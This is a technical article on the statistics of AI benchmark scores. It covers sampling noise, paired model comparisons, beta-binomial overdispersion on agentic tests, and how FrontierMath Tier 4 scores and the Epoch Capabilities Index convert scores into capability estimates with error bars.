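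| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the questions account for about two thirds of the variance of a single score but only about 1% of the variance of the gap between two models' scores. Nine runs per model would reduce the standard error of the gap from 1.9 points to 0.67, enough to detect a 1.9-point gap four times out of five. This agrees well with the figure of nine runs to detect a 2-point gain, which comes from different models. However, models from the same training run resemble one another more than competing companies' models do, so the questions probably account for more of the gap's variance in most leaderboard comparisons.

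The split also depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, answer-sampling noise was larger than question-sampling noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Scores that vary less between runs at a lower temperature may therefore be just as noisy overall, because repeated runs on the same questions don't measure question-sampling noise.

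A difference can be measurable without being important, as another of Wang's examples shows. On 100 true-or-false questions, model A has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and model B has a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the standard error of the gap is 7 points, which is too large to tell the models apart. With enough answers per question, B's one-point lead becomes clear. But if each model answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%.

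### Predicting the noise from the score alone

Wang also found that the total noise in the gap between two models' scores can be predicted from the scores themselves. The prediction assumes that two models with the same expected score μ have the same chance of solving each question, and that these chances follow a beta distribution with parameters μ and 1 − μ. Most of the chances are then near 0 or 1, so a typical model nearly always solves some questions and hardly ever solves others.

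A beta distribution with parameters a and b has a variance of μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1). With a + b = 1, the question part is exactly half of μ(1 − μ), and so is the answer part. In a paired comparison the question part cancels and the answer part doubles, which gives

standard error of the gap = √(μ(1 − μ)/N).

This equals the standard error of a single score, so the binomial formula also gives a usable standard error for a paired gap, even without question-by-question results.

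The prediction agreed well with the measured noise on SWE-bench Verified. The clearest exceptions were two results scoring near 30%, both involving a system called SWE-Fixer. They differed by a deterministic filter instead of a fresh set of answers, so there was less answer-sampling noise between them than predicted.

In the reference table, the measured error for a gap between two models is 1.9 points, somewhat below the predicted 2.2. Questions that no model can solve probably explain the difference. Wang suggests setting the chance of solving these questions to zero instead of drawing it from the beta distribution, and all 150 models failed the same 20% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. For two models that each score 50%, this change lowers the prediction from 2.2 points to 1.9.

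Wang's formula implies that a paired comparison needs half as many questions as an unpaired one. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) provides independent support for this, using five small open models on four benchmarks. Across its 40 comparisons, pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. The factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 for individual pairs, so the prediction is more reliable for a typical pair than for any particular one.

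The prediction fails near chance level. A model that guesses on four-option questions has a 0.25 chance of getting each one right, so there are no differences in difficulty for pairing to cancel. The variance of the gap is then 2μ(1 − μ)/N, twice the predicted value. Wang saw the measured noise move towards this value on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, when models scored close to chance.

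Wang's results are good evidence for a binomial error shape. If a + b is the same at every score, both parts of the noise are proportional to μ(1 − μ), so averaging over runs reduces the noise without changing its shape. In the data, a + b tended to be smaller for better models, whose chances of answering each question correctly were closer to 0 or 1. Answer-sampling noise makes up (a + b)/(a + b + 1) of the total, so on its own it should shrink slightly faster than the binomial shape implies as scores approach 100%.

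### Scatter between training checkpoints

All of these measurements use a fixed model. But training is also partly random, so a slightly different run would have produced a slightly different model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured this using checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. They define noise as the standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints of one run, divided by the average score. For the OLMo 2 models, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they used the last 30 checkpoints, saved 1,000 training steps apart.

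To check that the scatter between final checkpoints reflects more than the last stretch of training, they trained 20 further models with a billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their random starting values and ten only in the order of the training data. Benchmarks with more scatter between final checkpoints also had more scatter between starting values (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86). Analysts can therefore use checkpoints to find out which benchmarks are noisy with little extra computation. But the amounts of scatter may differ even when they are highly correlated, so analysts can't use the checkpoint scatter as the standard deviation between training runs.

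On MATH500, the noise was 54% of the average score for the smallest OLMo 2 model, 17% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 15% for the 13-billion and 9% for the 32-billion. Dividing by the average score creates much of this pattern. Under the binomial formula with 500 questions, a model scoring 5% has a standard error of 1.0 point, or 19% of its score. At a score of 50%, the standard error more than doubles to 2.2 points but is only 4.5% of the score. Studying how the size of the noise varies with the score therefore requires multiplying the MATH500 percentages by the average scores first.

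Heineman and colleagues found that some benchmarks, such as the yes-or-no reading test BoolQ, have little sampling noise by the usual formulas but scores that vary a lot between checkpoints. Having more questions didn't necessarily reduce the noise. Their largest benchmark, with about 30,000 questions written by a language model, was noisier than a 300-question sample of ARC-Easy, a school science test. If the noise came only from independent answers, a hundred times as many questions would have cut it to about a tenth. Small changes to a model's weights evidently shift many of its answers in the same direction.

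This method doesn't measure question-sampling noise, because every checkpoint is tested on the same questions. It does capture variation between checkpoints, which can't be measured by running a finished model repeatedly. A released model is one checkpoint, and if that checkpoint happens to be unusually good at one benchmark, it will score well on every run. Its score will be higher than the model's general capability would predict, and the excess will be part of the residual from the capability curve.

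### How many runs a stable ranking takes

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, measured how many runs it takes for a ranking of models to stop changing. They ran 11 open models 80 times on each of four mathematics competitions and took the ranking from all 80 runs as the reference. They then resampled the runs to find how many it took to reach that ranking and stay there. The average was 27.1 runs on BrUMO 2025 and 44.2 on HMMT 2025. On AIME 2025, the ranking didn't settle within 80 runs.

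They estimate the chance of a correct answer to each question with a Bayesian method that starts from a uniform prior. This ranks models in the same order as their average scores, so the method's advantage is that it provides error bars. With 20 models and 95% intervals, 80 runs separated only 11 distinct ranks on AIME 2025 and 14 on each of HMMT and BrUMO. Rankings based on the chance of at least one correct answer in several attempts (pass@k) settled more slowly, and even the best version took 48.5 runs on BrUMO and 69.5 on HMMT.

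Most of the difficulty in ranking models comes from pairs with close scores. In a simulation with 30 questions and known chances of a correct answer, two artificial models had expected scores of 60.8% and 62.13%. After 80 runs, the better one came out ahead 83.7% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence in the order took about 199 runs, and reaching 97.5% took about 285.

These numbers cover only answer-sampling noise. Because the questions stay the same, the error bars shrink towards zero as runs accumulate, even with only 30 questions. If half the questions had a 0.9 chance of being answered correctly and half had a 0.1 chance, as in the earlier example, the choice of 30 questions would still leave a standard error of 7.3 points in each model's score, however many runs there were. A ranking that is stable after 80 runs is therefore reliable for those 30 problems, but a new set could easily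 change the order of models that are close together.

### Whether a benchmark has enough questions

Kotawala's main proposal also deals with question-sampling noise. For each pair of models, N* is the number of questions needed, according to Miller's sample-size formula, to detect a gap of the observed size four times out of five. The resolution ratio is q = N/N*, where N is the actual number of questions, and Kotawala calls a gap resolved if q is at least 1. (Here "resolution" refers to the gap between two scores, whereas for the capability curve it refers to the smallest difference in capability.) The constant in Miller's formula is 7.85, and its square root is 2.8, so a gap is resolved if it is at least 2.8 standard errors wide.

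That is stricter than the usual significance test, which requires 1.96 standard errors. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test with 10,042 questions, two of the models differed by 0.46 points. The difference was just significant at the 5% level by one standard test and just short of it by another, and its q was about one half. A result right at the threshold always has a q of about one half, because a true gap of that size would reach significance in only half of repetitions.

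Of the 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved, including every gap of up to 2 points and none above 5 points. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala compared neighbours among the top ten models on a public leaderboard, and 4 of the 9 gaps were unresolved despite the 12,032 questions. Correcting for the questions' 14 subjects raised the count to 6. Resolving one gap of 6.6 points would take 432 questions without the correction but 13,621 with it, because the two models differed mainly in a few subjects. As in Qiu's analysis of MATH-500, the correction applies only if a new version of the test might cover different subjects.

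As Kotawala acknowledges, q contains no information about a single pair that a significance test doesn't. It is easier to interpret, but it depends on the observed gap, which is noisy, so N* is very uncertain for models that are nearly tied. With one answer per question, q includes both question-sampling and answer-sampling noise but can't separate them. It also treats both models and their setups as fixed, so it misses differences between scaffolds and random variation between training runs.

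On SWE-bench Verified, Wang's standard error of 1.9 points means that two single runs must differ by about 5.3 points for the gap to be resolved. Averaging over several runs lowers that threshold without new questions, because it reduces the variance of the per-question difference and therefore N*, the number of questions needed. On MATH500, about four fifths of that variance comes from answers changing between runs, so unlimited repetition would reduce N* to about a fifth of its single-run value.

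## AIME 2025 and Toolathlon: scores that vary more than the binomial model allows

Some results scatter more than independent binomial sampling would produce, which statisticians call overdispersion. A single right-or-wrong answer can't be overdispersed. Its mark is always 0 or 1, so if the average mark is μ, the variance is μ(1 − μ), even if the chance of success itself varies. Suppose an AI model has a 90% chance of solving a problem on good days and a 10% chance on bad days, and both kinds of day are equally common. One attempt on a random day succeeds half the time and has a variance of 0.25, the same as a fair coin toss.

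If all ten attempts instead happen on the same day, the model will usually succeed about nine times or about once. The number of successes then has a standard deviation of 4.1, compared with 1.6 for ten coin tosses. Overdispersion therefore requires several answers to have something in common, such as a success rate that shifts from one day to the next.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists possible causes of such shifts in agentic tests, including API settings, retry rules, timeouts and external environments. But these cause overdispersion only if they affect several answers together, for instance if an email service goes down and every task that needs it fails.

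### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model describes this situation by letting the success rate p vary according to a beta distribution with mean μ and concentration κ (in the usual notation, parameters κμ and κ(1 − μ)). Given p, each of the n answers is independently right with probability p. The smaller κ is, the more p varies, and when κ is large, p stays close to μ and the model is almost binomial.

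The variance of p is μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1). For a given p, the number of right answers has a variance of np(1 − p), which averages nμ(1 − μ) × κ/(κ + 1). The variation in p adds n² times the variance of p. The total is

nμ(1 − μ) × (κ + n)/(κ + 1) = nμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1)].

The factor in square brackets is the overdispersion. With n = 30 and κ = 20 it is 2.4, so the standard error grows by about 54%. At an expected score of 50%, it rises from 9.1 percentage points to 14.1. For a single answer (n = 1), the factor is 1 for any κ.

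The quantity 1/(κ + 1) is the correlation between two answers that share a success rate, so the factor is the same as the design effect for grouped questions. This correlation also limits how much more answers can reduce the standard error. With κ = 20 and an expected score of 50%, the standard error never falls below 10.9 points, however many answers share the rate.

For fixed n and κ, the factor is the same at every expected score, so the error shape stays binomial and only the noise scale σ increases, as with grouped questions. The shape would change if κ depended on the score. In Zhou's programming results, the correlation between attempts at the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 for models scoring between 31% and 87%. With five attempts per problem, this correlation multiplied the standard error by 1.8 to 2.2. The four models above 80% had correlations of 0.66 or less, so the error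 shrank slightly faster at high scores than the binomial shape implies.

### Ability, difficulty and κ

*Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, ICML 2026 workshop) applied a beta-binomial model to AIME 2025 and Toolathlon. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks that take about 20 turns on average. Agents have to work across applications such as Gmail, Notion and Kubernetes, for example by collecting homework from emails, running the students' code and entering grades in a course system.

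Buran and Čadek start from the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory. It applies the capability curve to single tasks, with the same slope for every task, so the chance of success depends only on the difference between the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Tasks therefore have the same order of difficulty for every agent. The beta-binomial extension adds a single κ for the whole data set, which lets results vary more around these predictions than binomial sampling allows.

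On both benchmarks, the extension fitted the data markedly better, and standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, which isn't surprising. *CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark, fits a binomial Rasch model to agents that each attempted all 250 tasks four times, and the fitted abilities follow the order of the average scores. Adding κ mostly changes the estimated uncertainty in those averages.

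Interpreting κ requires knowing which answers share a success rate. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Buran and Čadek's colleagues at the security company AISLE, builds on their work and gives the formula for the statistical model. It tested whether ten inexpensive AI models could rediscover 95 known software vulnerabilities. Each model made four passes over every vulnerability under each of two conditions, or 7,600 passes in all. In the formula, n is the number of passes by one scanner on one vulnerability, so it is 4, not 95. Each pair of scanner and vulnerability has its own success rate, which can differ from the Rasch prediction but is the same for all of that pair's passes.

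This greatly changes the size of the effect. The calculation with n = 30 applies if all 30 questions in an AIME run share one success rate. If κ instead describes repeated attempts by one agent at one question, n is the number of attempts. With κ = 20, the standard error then grows by only 5% for three attempts and not at all for one.

It also means that repeated passes agree more than the binomial model predicts, because the extra variation is between pairs of agent and task. Simecek and colleagues describe a small κ in one place as a sign that passes agree less than independent coin flips, and in another as a sign that they are more correlated. The formula supports the second description. When the Rasch model predicts a 50% success rate, two passes agree 50% of the time if they are independent and 56% of the time if κ is 6.8.

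The evidence for this kind of overdispersion in *HoF-Bench* is strong. Simecek and colleagues compared statistical models by their expected log predictive density, which measures how much probability a fitted model assigns to results left out of the fit. The beta-binomial version of the Rasch model scored 155 higher than the binomial version, with a standard error of 21. When they allowed some vulnerabilities to separate strong scanners from weak ones more sharply than others, the beta-binomial version still scored 105 higher, so κ was still needed.

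The κ of 6.8 comes from a companion study, *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, which ran 50 language models ten times on each of 50 vulnerabilities. With n = 10, the variance is 2.15 times the binomial variance, and the standard error is 47% larger. Where the fitted model predicts a success rate of 50%, the actual rates have a standard deviation of 18 points. This variation remains even though the fitted model gives each language model three abilities instead of one. The study deliberately chose vulnerabilities that language models detect on some runs and miss on others, so this κ may not apply to ordinary benchmarks.

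### Bad runs or uneven strengths

The extra variation on Toolathlon could have two explanations. Whole runs may go well or badly, because of a slow server or a failing service, or agents may have lasting strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks that a single ability number can't capture. Only the first would make an agent's score vary more from run to run than it would if its answers were independent.

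Li and colleagues ran each of 17 model configurations three times on the 108 tasks and reported the standard deviation of the score, the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved all three times. The difference between the two shares is the share of tasks with mixed results, and a third of it estimates the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 51.9% of tasks at least once and 20.4% every time, so 31.5% were mixed and the estimated variance is 0.105. If tasks succeed or fail independently within a run, the score's standard deviation between runs should be √(0.105/108), or 3.1 percentage points. The published value is 2.7, which becomes 3.3 with the usual correction for small samples.

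Three runs say little about a single model, but together the 17 configurations give a fairly precise answer. The table shows typical standard deviations between runs, calculated by averaging the variances:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All 17 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, with the small-sample correction | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Expected if tasks are independent within a run | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Binomial formula | 4.7 | 3.8 |

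The observed scatter matches what independent answers would produce, so there is no sign that some runs were better or worse as a whole. The binomial formula gives a larger number because it includes noise from sampling questions, which is absent here because all three runs used the same tasks. Toolathlon runs each task in its own container, which probably helps prevent failures from spreading between tasks. This test could still miss smaller shifts of a point or so that affect a whole run.

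*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed 2,286 pairs of model and task from Toolathlon, with three runs per pair. The model succeeded in all three runs in 12.5% of pairs, failed in all three in 65.0% and had mixed results in 22.5%. If every pair had the same success rate, 54% would have been mixed. Much of the gap between 22.5% and 54% must come from differences in task difficulty and model ability. The Rasch model already includes these differences, so the gap alone doesn't show that the Rasch model fails.

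Agents with similar overall scores provide better evidence. GPT-5 scored 30.6% on Toolathlon and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 29.9%, so a Rasch model would give them almost the same ability and predict almost the same score on any group of tasks. But on finance tasks Claude scored 30.0% and GPT-5 scored 13.3%, while on technology tasks GPT-5 scored 40.4% and Claude scored 26.3%. These groups have only 10 and 19 tasks, so chance may explain part of the differences. Still, we would expect such differences if a task's difficulty depends on the agent, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that it can.

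Lee also studied why the same model solves a task on some runs and fails it on others. Successful runs kept closer to the tools that most successful agents used for that task, but the difference became clear only late in the run. After one unusual tool call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too, so small deviations can grow until the run fails. This makes a run's outcome hard to predict, but it doesn't cause overdispersion, because each run is scored as a single 0 or 1 however strongly its steps depend on one another.

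The share of the variation that comes from agents' particular strengths is less certain. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compares two methods across several benchmarks. One attributes 40–57% of the variation to interactions between task and model, and the other attributes only 1–11%. The first method does not separate out unexplained variation, so its figures are best read as upper bounds.

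Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* is more favourable to the Rasch model, describing it as a good fit for AI benchmark data. This is compatible with Buran and Čadek's result, because many benchmark data sets have only one answer per model and question, and κ then has no effect on the probability of any outcome. A binomial Rasch model can fit such data well and still underestimate the uncertainty in scores from repeated attempts.

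An agent's strengths on particular tasks cause error only in claims about its general ability, and more attempts at the same tasks can't remove that error. But a binomial Rasch model treats every attempt as independent evidence about ability, so its error bars shrink too quickly with more attempts.

### HiBayES and the GAIA benchmark

Luettgau and colleagues had already recommended beta-binomial models for agentic tests in 2025. Their hierarchical framework, HiBayES, estimates results on different tests jointly. Its simplest example is a binomial model of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model estimates a success rate of 47% for coding (95% interval: 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (95% interval: 83% to 85%).

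Averaging all the answers would give an overall score of about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the scores for the two areas, with a wide interval that covers both. But its intervals for the separate areas are almost the same as the binomial ones. Luettgau and colleagues describe the conventional error bars as much narrower, but they compare bars of one standard error with 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide by definition.

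Their agentic example uses GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants with 165 tasks at three levels of difficulty. They tested o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview with up to ten attempts per task, and varied how much reasoning o1 and o3-mini did before answering. This produced 11,650 results. They first checked for overdispersion by plotting the success rate on each task. Most rates were close to 0 or 1, which a binomial model with one common success rate can't reproduce.

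As a second check, Luettgau and colleagues fitted a binomial and a beta-binomial model with the same terms for AI model, difficulty and reasoning effort, and compared them using WAIC, which estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data. The beta-binomial model did better. According to its estimates, more reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks, but not clearly on hard ones.

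This comparison is weaker evidence than the one in *HoF-Bench* that agents have particular strengths. Luettgau and colleagues say their binomial model doesn't estimate a separate success rate for each task, although the formula they print includes a task effect. If the fitted model left that effect out, the beta-binomial model may have fitted better only because some GAIA tasks are harder than others for every agent. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek and colleagues gave each vulnerability its own difficulty in both versions of the model, so differences in difficulty can't explain why their beta-binomial version fitted better.

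## FrontierMath Tier 4 read with a constant error

For most benchmarks, only one score per model is public, so people outside the testing organisation can't estimate the noise from repeated attempts. They can still estimate it from residuals, the distances between many models' scores and the capability curve. Residuals also include the effects of differences in setup and models' particular strengths, which reruns don't reveal.

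*A benchmark is a sensor*, a May 2026 post by Ihle and Bynke on the forum LessWrong, uses residuals in about the simplest way possible. It compares a benchmark to a sensor that works only within a certain range. Outside that range, the tasks are either all too hard or all too easy, so the score hardly responds to differences in capability. Their method turns any single score into a capability estimate with an error bar.

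### Two readings of Tier 4

Ihle and Bynke fitted the curves with Epoch AI's public code for the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated one noise level per benchmark from the residuals and assumed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) error of that size at every expected score. Dividing the noise by the curve's steepness converts it into index points. Each benchmark then has three parameters: difficulty, slope and noise.

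Their worked example is FrontierMath Tier 4. The method converts a score of 50% to an index of 161.6 ± 0.75 and a score of 95% to 176 ± 4, where both errors are one standard deviation. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models, so the first error bar covers about six weeks of progress from end to end and the second about seven months. The record in November 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2's 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

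Ihle and Bynke don't state the slope or the noise level in their example, but a reader can work both out from the two results. A score of 50% puts the model exactly at the benchmark's difficulty, so D is 161.6. A score of 95% lies ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944 units further along the logistic curve, and 14.4 index points further up the scale:

α = 2.944/14.4 ≈ 0.204

At 50% the steepness is α/4, or 5.1 percentage points of score per index point. An error of 0.75 index points therefore corresponds to a noise level of

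s = 0.75 × 0.204/4 ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. Because 176 is a rounded number, the noise could be anywhere from 3.7 to 4.0. At 95% the steepness is 0.204 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0097, and 0.038/0.0097 gives 3.9, which matches the published ± 4.

This match confirms that the noise is the same at both scores, but it isn't a test of the slope. Whatever the slope, the curve is 5.3 times as steep at 50% as at 95%, so a constant error always grows by that factor. (A binomial-shaped error with the same noise scale would have given about ± 1.7.)

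The slope is close to ARC-AGI's 0.21. At that slope, a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 14 index points, or roughly a year of progress at the frontier.

At a score of 95%, the accurate error bar is asymmetric and runs from about 173 to 183. Two standard deviations above 95% would be a score of 103%, and the curve has no index for that score.

### Less noise than 48 problems should produce

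The fitted noise of 3.8 percentage points looks too small for such a short test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the version in use in May 2026, which had 50 problems, two of them public and the other 48 counted towards the score. Each counted problem is worth 2.1 percentage points, so the noise is less than two problems.

For 48 independent problems, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 7.2 points at an expected score of 50%, almost twice the fitted value. Epoch AI's published error bars, 19% ± 6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 2% ± 2% for Grok 4, agree with the formula. With noise of 7.2 points, a score of 50% would give an index of 161.6 ± 1.4.

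Several other errors should increase the noise. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, one in the grader and one in the problem statement. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 (high) had solved the first problem, and they solved the second once it was corrected. Two problems are worth 4.2 points. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 attempts never finished because connections to the model's servers failed. They were counted as wrong, which may have lowered its score by up to 6 points.

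The error bars on the whole index also suggest that ± 0.75 is too narrow. Epoch AI put OpenAI's o3 at 147.06, with a 90% interval from 145.34 to 148.51, or about 1.6 points either way. A standard deviation of 0.75 corresponds to a 90% interval of ± 1.2. One score on 48 problems would then be more informative than all of o3's results together. The intervals differ partly because Epoch AI's includes uncertainty about the curves, whereas Ihle and Bynke treat each curve as exactly known.

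### Why the residuals came out small

Pooling is probably the main reason. Few models did well on Tier 4 when it was new, and a model with an expected score of 2% can't land far from it. If an analyst combines many small residuals from scores near zero with a few large ones from the middle of the curve, the estimated error is too low for scores in the middle.

The scores that Epoch AI published for an early version of the index show this on the main set of FrontierMath, which is easier than Tier 4. About three quarters of the scores were below 10%, and none was above 27%. Nine results from models with an index between 127 and 131 were all 0% or 1%. The six results from models between 143 and 147 ranged from 10% to 20%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Sampling noise for 290 problems at that level is 2.0 points, so differences in setup or in the models' particular strengths must have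 added a good deal of the spread.

Pooling mostly low-scoring models can give a constant error that is much too small for a model scoring near 50%. Suppose ten models are tested on 48 problems, seven with an expected score of 2% and three with 25%, and binomial sampling is the only source of error. The standard deviation is 2.0 points for the models at 2% and 6.3 points for those at 25%. The square root of the average variance across the ten models is 3.8 points, the same as the fitted value, but a model with an expected score of 50% would have a standard deviation of 7.2 points.

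Unequal difficulty also lowers the noise. All the models face the same 48 problems, so much of the question-sampling noise in the binomial formula is absent from the residuals. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six problems, but only eight different problems between them. Their results therefore differed on four of the 48 problems, which implies an answer-sampling noise of 2.9 points, compared with 4.8 from the binomial formula. If answer-sampling made up the same share of the variance at a score of 50%, it would be about 4.5 points, not far above 3.8. Four differences are weak evidence, though, and one run used the ChatGPT web app while the other used Epoch AI's own scaffold.

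Fitting also pulls the curve towards the data, because each Tier 4 score helps to determine the benchmark's difficulty and slope, as well as the capability of the model that earned it. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 parameters from 1,324 scores, which makes residuals about 10% too small on average. On scores left out of the fit, the root-mean-square error was 9.9 points, averaged over all benchmarks. On scores included in the fit, the typical error was about 7 points, if their published measure of fit, the AIC, follows the standard least-squares formula. The fitted noise for Tier 4 is about half the average, although Tier 4 would be expected to be noisier than average because most benchmarks have more than its 48 questions.

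### How precisely residuals determine the noise

Even a well-constructed noise estimate is rough if it comes from few models. When n residuals are independent and follow the same bell curve, the estimated variance has a relative error of √(2/n). Taking the square root halves a small relative error, so the noise estimate has a relative error of about

1/√(2n).

The uncertainty is 22% of the estimate with ten models, 14% with 25 and 10% with 50. With ten models, an estimate of 3.8 points is uncertain by about 0.8 points.

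Chance alone is unlikely to explain the low value. If the true noise were 7.2 points for all ten models, an estimate of 3.8 or less would occur only about 1.5% of the time. But the formula overstates the estimate's precision when some residuals are much less noisy than others. In the example with seven models at 2% and three at 25%, the three higher-scoring models contribute 80% of the variance. The estimate is then about as precise as one from four or five equally noisy residuals, with a relative error of 33%.

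A mixture of quiet and noisy residuals also has more values near zero and more values far from zero than a bell curve would. An analyst can reduce the problem by dividing each residual by √(μ(1 − μ)) before pooling, or by using only models with expected scores in a middle range, such as 20% to 80%. The second option avoids any assumption about the tails, but it may leave almost no data for a new benchmark.

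### Mathematical ability and general capability

An index reading of 161.6 ± 0.75 is meant to describe a model's general capability, but Tier 4 contains only mathematics. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an index of 170 on mathematics benchmarks and 166 overall. If a model's general capability equals Tier 4's difficulty but its mathematical capability is 4 index points higher, it should score 69% instead of 50%. The residual would be 19 percentage points, which is five times the fitted noise.

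According to a May 2026 analysis summarised on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page, Claude models tend to do worse at mathematics than their general index implies. The gap was within 1 point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but larger for earlier models. In the middle of the Tier 4 curve, even a 1-point gap changes the score by 5 percentage points, more than the fitted noise. Near zero, the same gap changes the score by almost nothing, so weak models' scores contain hardly any information about this kind of error.

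### The upper part of the curve

The 95% reading depends on a part of the curve that no model had reached. Ho and colleagues warn that most scores on new benchmarks lie on the flat lower part, which tends to make the estimated difficulty too high and leaves it very uncertain. They also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% instead of the logistic curve, and it predicted left-out scores equally well. On a straight line as steep as the middle of Tier 4's curve, a score of 95% would mean an index of 170.4 instead of 176, and the error would still be ± 0.75. The growth of the error to ± 4 therefore comes at least as much from the assumed shape of the curve as from the data.

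Faulty problems make this reading even less certain. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the June 2026 revision, which corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 41 private ones. Epoch AI puts the old version's error rate at 40%. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score was about 60%, so no model could have reached 95%. A score of 50% would then have meant solving 83% of the sound problems, which is well past the steepest part of the curve.

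A rough correction keeps the same slope but sets the score at an index of 161.6 to 83%. This lowers the difficulty to about 154, so a score of 95% implies an index of about 168. That is 8 points lower than the original curve implies, a difference of twice the stated error. GPT-6 Astra's result fits the corrected curve better. At its index of 166, the original curve predicts a score of 71% and the corrected one predicts 92%, while OpenAI reported 98% on the revised test. The comparison is only approximate because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. Epoch AI also now rescales scores from the old version of the test so that the highest possible score becomes 100%.

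### Where a constant error is good enough

Ihle and Bynke present their calculation as a toy model and tell readers to take the specific curves "with a huge grain of salt". They acknowledge that the constant error fits badly in the tails, where scores vary less than at the midpoint, and that the method works best for scores in the middle range.

Within that range, assuming a constant error introduces little inaccuracy. If the true error has a binomial shape, it is only 20% smaller at a score of 20% or 80% than at 50%, and a noise estimate from ten models is uncertain by more than that. At 95%, the true error would be 56% smaller than at 50%. A constant Gaussian error of 3.8 points also allows impossible scores near 0% and 100%. With an expected score of 95%, about one score in ten would be above 100%, and with an expected score of 2%, three in ten would be negative.

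The constant error was already implicit in the curves, which Ho and colleagues fitted by least squares. This method minimises the sum of the squared residuals, so a four-point residual counts as much at 98% as at 50%. That weighting is ideal only if the error is the same everywhere. Ihle and Bynke relaxed the assumption slightly by giving each benchmark its own noise level, and Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, replaced the least-squares fit in November.

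Unlike the binomial formula, which covers only sampling error, the method in principle captures every kind of error that makes a model depart from the curve, and it needs only published scores. On a test with thousands of questions, sampling noise is tiny, so residuals give a much more realistic error bar.

### Information and equivalent questions

A commenter on the post pointed out that the model closely resembles the two-parameter version of item response theory, in which each question has a difficulty and a slope. Specialists usually plot information, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, so higher values mean higher precision. Ihle and Bynke plotted the standard error because its units are easier to interpret.

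Information is more convenient than error for combining results, because it adds across independent measurements. Two benchmarks with errors of ± 0.75 have an information of 1.78 each and 3.56 together, which corresponds to an error of ± 0.53.

One of the authors replied with an idea for a new measure: the number of right-or-wrong questions that would give the same sensitivity as a benchmark. For identical, independent questions with the benchmark's own slope, this is easy to calculate. Each question has an information of α²μ(1 − μ), and under a constant error s the benchmark has α²μ²(1 − μ)²/s². Dividing the second by the first gives μ(1 − μ)/s². The values for Tier 4 are:

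| Expected score | Error in index points | Information | Equivalent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.78 | 170 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.73 | 109 |
| 95% | 3.9 | 0.064 | 32 |
| 98% | 9.6 | 0.011 | 13 |

The number of identical questions that would give the same error changes with the score, so no fixed set of identical questions has a constant error. The number equals Tier 4's actual 48 at scores of about 8% and 92%. Between those scores, the constant error is smaller than 48 identical questions would give, and outside them it is larger. If the error had a binomial shape, the number would be the same at every score.

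The author also doubted that the answer would be unique, since different sets of questions can have the same sensitivity. At Tier 4's midpoint, for example, 170 identical questions with a slope of 0.204 would give an error of ± 0.75, and so would 48 questions of widely varying difficulty, each with a slope of about 0.72. A model at that level would solve some of the 48 almost every time and fail others almost every time, so only the few in between would add much noise. The two cases can be distinguished by results on individual questions, but not by the benchmark's overall score.

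## The Epoch Capabilities Index since November 2026: a binomial-shaped error with a fitted scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability, so that Epoch AI can compare models over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to saturate. Until November 2026, Epoch AI calculated the index by least squares, using a framework that Ho and colleagues developed with Google DeepMind researchers. On 4 November, Álvarez and Barry replaced this method with a Bayesian model. The new model keeps the same capability curve, but the error around it has a binomial shape, and each benchmark has its own noise scale.

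### From least squares to a beta distribution

In the new model, a score with an expected value of μ has a standard deviation of

2σ√(μ(1 − μ)).

At μ = 0.5 the square root is 1/2, so the standard deviation is σ. It falls to 0.8σ at an expected score of 80%, 0.44σ at 95% and 0.28σ at 98%.

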